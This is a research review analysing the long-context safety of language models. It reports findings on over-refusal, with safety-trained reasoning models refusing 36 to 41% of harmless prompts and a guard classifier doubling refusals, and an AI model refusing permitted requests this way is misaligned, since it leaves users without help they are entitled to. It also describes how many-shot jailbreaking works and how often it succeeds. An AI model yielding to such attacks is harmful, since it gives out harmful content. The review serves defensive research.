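The projection is very sensitive to small errors because the exponent $1/a$ is very large when $a$ is close to zero. On the fitted line, the logarithm of resistance starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.011 ± 0.002 each time the number of examples doubles. The projection assumes that failures begin where this line reaches zero, which could be anywhere between about 200 and 2,200 examples within that margin of error.

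The threshold for failure is just as uncertain. In a test where the service stripped the chat template's role markers from the user's text, the original model's value was −0.06 after 48 examples, but the judges found 99% of its answers appropriate. If failures begin only at −0.06, the same line predicts them after more than 20,000 examples.

The paper gives the model's window as 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 accepts 128K, so a direct test with a 32,000-token input was possible.

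### What developers disclose about their training

To counter many-shot jailbreaking, Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on examples of safe behaviour after unsafe demonstrations in the prompt. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, this neutralized even attacks with 256 demonstrations. Meta tested long inputs with many-shot prompts and with questions about long documents.

Meta's claim is hard to reconcile with Ackerman and Panickssery's results, because the model that failed so often after 48 examples in their tests belongs to the family Meta describes. The claim may hold mainly for Meta's larger models, or for the kinds of harm in its own tests. Meta may also not count insults as a safety failure. But the original model also answered inappropriately about 45% of the time on one set of harmful requests. So a clear decline evidently remained in the 8-billion-parameter model after Meta's fine-tuning,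 at least on prompts that Meta had not written.

Developers can also add safeguards without retraining the model. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier checks inputs and outputs for harmful content. Using it for both cut violations in English by 86% but roughly doubled the refusal rate for harmless requests. Those figures are not specific to long inputs, where guard models tend to miss more. Anil and colleagues had more success with a warning placed before and after the prompt, which cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test with 205 bad examples. They had not yet measured the warning's effect on ordinary answers. Safety prompts had a similarly large effect in *LongSafety*, the benchmark of harmful instructions about documents.

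The disclosures from 2025 and 2026 cover outcomes better than they cover training data. The Qwen team gives length limits for some stages of training, but OpenAI's posts on long conversations and long agent runs give neither the lengths of the training examples nor failure rates at different lengths. OpenAI found that memory training kept a model within its limits for longer. This could mean that the gap moved to longer contexts, or that it closed and the agents later failed for some other reason.

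### Training on long documents

Many-shot prompts are an unusual kind of long input because nearly every part of them pushes the model towards compliance. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of long inputs in *LongSafetyBench*. They revised the paper in February 2025 and renamed it *LongSafety*, after their training set. Yida Lu and colleagues have an unrelated benchmark of the same name.

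Their test has about 1,200 questions in ten tasks. Some are about a harmful sentence hidden in an unrelated text, while others ask for criminal methods from a crime novel or include a long run of harmful dialogue. The model chooses among listed answers, usually four. Its score is the percentage of questions on which it picks the safe answer, averaged over the ten tasks. Guessing would score about 30%.

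Choosing a refusal from a list is much easier than producing one, so a model could pick the safe option on this benchmark and still write a harmful answer when given no options. The scoring is also odd. GPT-4 Turbo could reliably find a harmless sentence hidden in a long text, but when the researchers replaced it with a sentence recommending a bank robbery, the model more often answered that the text contained no such information. The benchmark counts that answer as a failure, although it doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

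In the original version of their work, Huang and colleagues trained InternLM2.5-7B on 11,000 multiple-choice questions, and its score rose from 43% to 73%. In the revision, they trained it on questions with written answers, and its score rose from 41% to 47%. The training tasks also changed, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the original gain probably came from practice at picking the right kind of option.

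#### Results at three lengths

The revised training set has 17,000 examples with an average length of 40,900 tokens. Huang and colleagues trained six models on it with a limit of 32,000 tokens per example. Since 38% of the examples are longer than that, the average length in training must have been well below 32,000. They then tested each model with inputs limited to 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, cutting text from the middle of longer inputs. The table gives the percentage of safe choices before and after training, with the gain in brackets.

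| Model | 32K limit | 64K limit | 128K limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 → 50.6 (+7.4) | 48.8 → 52.2 (+3.4) | 49.3 → 50.7 (+1.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 → 52.2 (+3.4) | 44.3 → 51.9 (+7.6) | 43.7 → 52.1 (+8.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 → 66.5 (+15.1) | 49.8 → 64.8 (+15.0) | 49.6 → 64.6 (+15.0) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 (+6.0) | 37.4 → 44.9 (+7.5) | 37.3 → 45.5 (+8.2) |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 40.9 → 47.2 (+6.3) | 40.2 → 46.2 (+6.0) | 40.4 → 46.0 (+5.6) |
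| InternLM3-8B | 48.4 → 56.3 (+7.9) | 48.8 → 56.0 (+7.2) | 49.2 → 56.7 (+7.5) |
| Average | 44.9 → 52.6 (+7.7) | 44.9 → 52.7 (+7.8) | 44.9 → 52.6 (+7.7) |

Llama-3.1-8B gained less from training at the higher limits, mainly because the untrained model did better there. Its score after training stayed between 50.6 and 52.2, so the smaller gain does little to show that training wears off beyond the training length. The gain grew with length in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the average gain across the six models hardly changed.

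Huang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the training generalizes to longer inputs. But the bottom row shows that the six models averaged 44.9% at every limit before training, so there was no decline with length for training to remove. Training improved the models' choices by about the same amount at every limit. This is a useful gain, but an experiment without a decline can't show whether training closes a gap or moves it.

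The way the researchers varied length may have hidden a decline. About 57% of the test questions are shorter than 32,000 tokens, so they were identical at all three limits. About 43% grew when the limit rose to 64,000, and 29% grew again when it rose to 128,000. Only that 43% could show an effect of length, so the effect would look less than half its true size in the overall score. For example, the 5.6-point rise in the untrained Llama-3.1-8B implies a rise of roughly 13 points on the questions that got longer.

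Cutting from the middle may explain this large rise, which is surprising if length weakens safety. In several tasks the harmful passage can be anywhere in the text, and the model must read it to answer safely. At the 32,000-token limit, the cut removes most of a 100,000-token text, often including that passage. Raising the limit restores the passage but also lengthens the input, so any loss from length could offset the gain from seeing the passage. Adding harmless text to a complete short question would have avoided this problem.

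#### Noticing harm and acting on it

Huang and colleagues also counted choices that showed awareness of harm, whether or not they were safe. These counts relate to the separate directions for harm and refusal that other researchers found inside models. In Llama-3.1-8B, training raised awareness from 63% to 72%, while the proportion of aware choices that were also safe stayed at about 70%. In Qwen2.5-7B, awareness rose from 71% to 76%, and the proportion of aware choices that were also safe rose from 73% to 87%. Training on the same data seems to have mainly improved awareness of harm in Llama and the safety of aware choices in Qwen. These results are weak evidence about the models' internals because they come from multiple-choice answers, but they suggest that long-context safety training doesn't necessarily improve the same step in every model.

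### The same training data without the long context

Huang and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of the long inputs in their training set from the effect of its other content. They kept the questions and answers but removed the long context or, for conversations, everything before the final exchange. They also tried two public safety datasets with short examples, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. In every case they mixed in an equal share of ordinary long-context data so that the model would still train on long inputs.

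| Safety data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| Their own data, long context removed | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Their own data, complete | 54.5 | 63.7 |

They conclude that safety on long inputs does not follow from combining short safety data with general long-context training. The results support a weaker version of that claim. In both models, the shortened data produced more than 60% of the gain from the complete data. The choice of questions and answers mattered more than input length, and the public datasets probably did badly because their contents were less similar to the test.

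The long context added another 4.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.6 in Qwen2.5-7B. On a test of this size, chance alone gives each score an error of a little over one point, so these differences are modest. Mixing in the ordinary long-context data had an effect nearly as large, raising the score from the complete safety data by 3.9 points in Llama and lowering it by 2.8 in Qwen.

Most of Llama's extra gain came from the many-shot questions, where it scored 35% before training, 41% after training on the shortened data and 66% after training on the complete data. A difference of 25 points on 100 questions is too large to attribute to chance, and it fits Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that training on many bad examples can teach this model to resist them. Qwen already scored 80% on that task, and its extra gain came from questions about documents.

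The control has a weakness, because some questions make little sense without their context. For example, a question about a harmful sentence hidden in a document can't be answered properly without the document. The shortened data is therefore somewhat worse as well as shorter, which may explain part of the complete data's advantage. With many-shot prompts, the model has to learn to resist the context itself, and it can't learn that from data with the context removed.

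Huang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with higher length limits on the training examples. It scored 50.6% with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 51.9% with 64,000, and 56.9% with 128,000. The test inputs apparently still stopped at 32,000 tokens, since the other scores match those from the earlier test at that limit. If so, training at positions beyond 32,000 can't directly explain the improvement, because the test never reached them. Higher limits also left more training examples uncut, which may be why they helped.

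Training with the longest limit helped least on short prompts. On a set of short harmful questions strengthened with known attack techniques, the untrained model scored 5.9. Training raised the score to 27.6 with the 32,000-token limit and 34.9 with the 64,000-token limit, but only to 17.7 with the 128,000-token limit. Training on longer inputs may have left the model less prepared for short ones, though a single run at each limit can't establish a trend.

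### How well short safety training carries over

If safety learned on short inputs carried over fully, the models that are safest on short prompts should also be safest on long ones. Huang and colleagues compared their safety ranking on long inputs with a public leaderboard for short prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro was first on short prompts and sixth on long inputs, while Llama-3.1-70B went from seventh to third. For the nine models in both rankings, the rank correlation is about 0.47, where 1 would mean identical order. This suggests some carry-over, but with only nine models it could easily be chance, and the two tests differ in much more than length.

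A preliminary experiment in their original version looks more direct. The researchers put irrelevant text of varying length before multiple-choice safety questions, and Llama 2 7B's scores fell substantially as the text grew. However, they had stretched the model's window to 16,000 tokens, four times its trained length, by adjusting its position encoding. Without a comparison on harmless questions, we can't tell whether the fall reflects general trouble with long inputs. Hadeliya and colleagues did test harmless tasks and found that refusal rose with length in one model and fell in another, so safety training on short inputs doesn't seem to carry over uniformly to long ones.

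Adding longer prompts to safety training does not necessarily help. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), a guard model scored Qwen2.5-7B's answers during training, and the researchers added 1,970 ordinary encyclopedia questions with up to 1,000 words of text. The model became more helpful, but its harmfulness score after training was 0.05, compared with 0.03 without the longer prompts and 0.16 before this training. The researchers suggest that longer prompts may make the training signal for harm less stable. A thousand words is not long by current standards, and both final scores are very low, so the result is a reason for caution more than evidence of a problem. Still, it suggests that developers should not expect long but harmless training data to teach refusal.

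A model can also score well on long harmful inputs by refusing too many requests in general. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen, that other researchers had given extra safety training. Both gave safe answers to every harmful request that the input stated outright, but were less reliable when they had to infer the aim. On a standard set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, they refused 41.2% and 36.4%, while the original model refused 1.6%.

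In the failure-length formula, such training raises $C$ for harmful and harmless requests together. Failures would then occur at greater lengths, but the model would be no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Ackerman and Panickssery checked for this on short prompts and found the opposite, which makes their result more convincing. Huang and colleagues found that general knowledge and long-document skills held up, but they did not count refusals of harmless requests. Some of their models' gains could therefore come from being more likely to choose whichever option declines.
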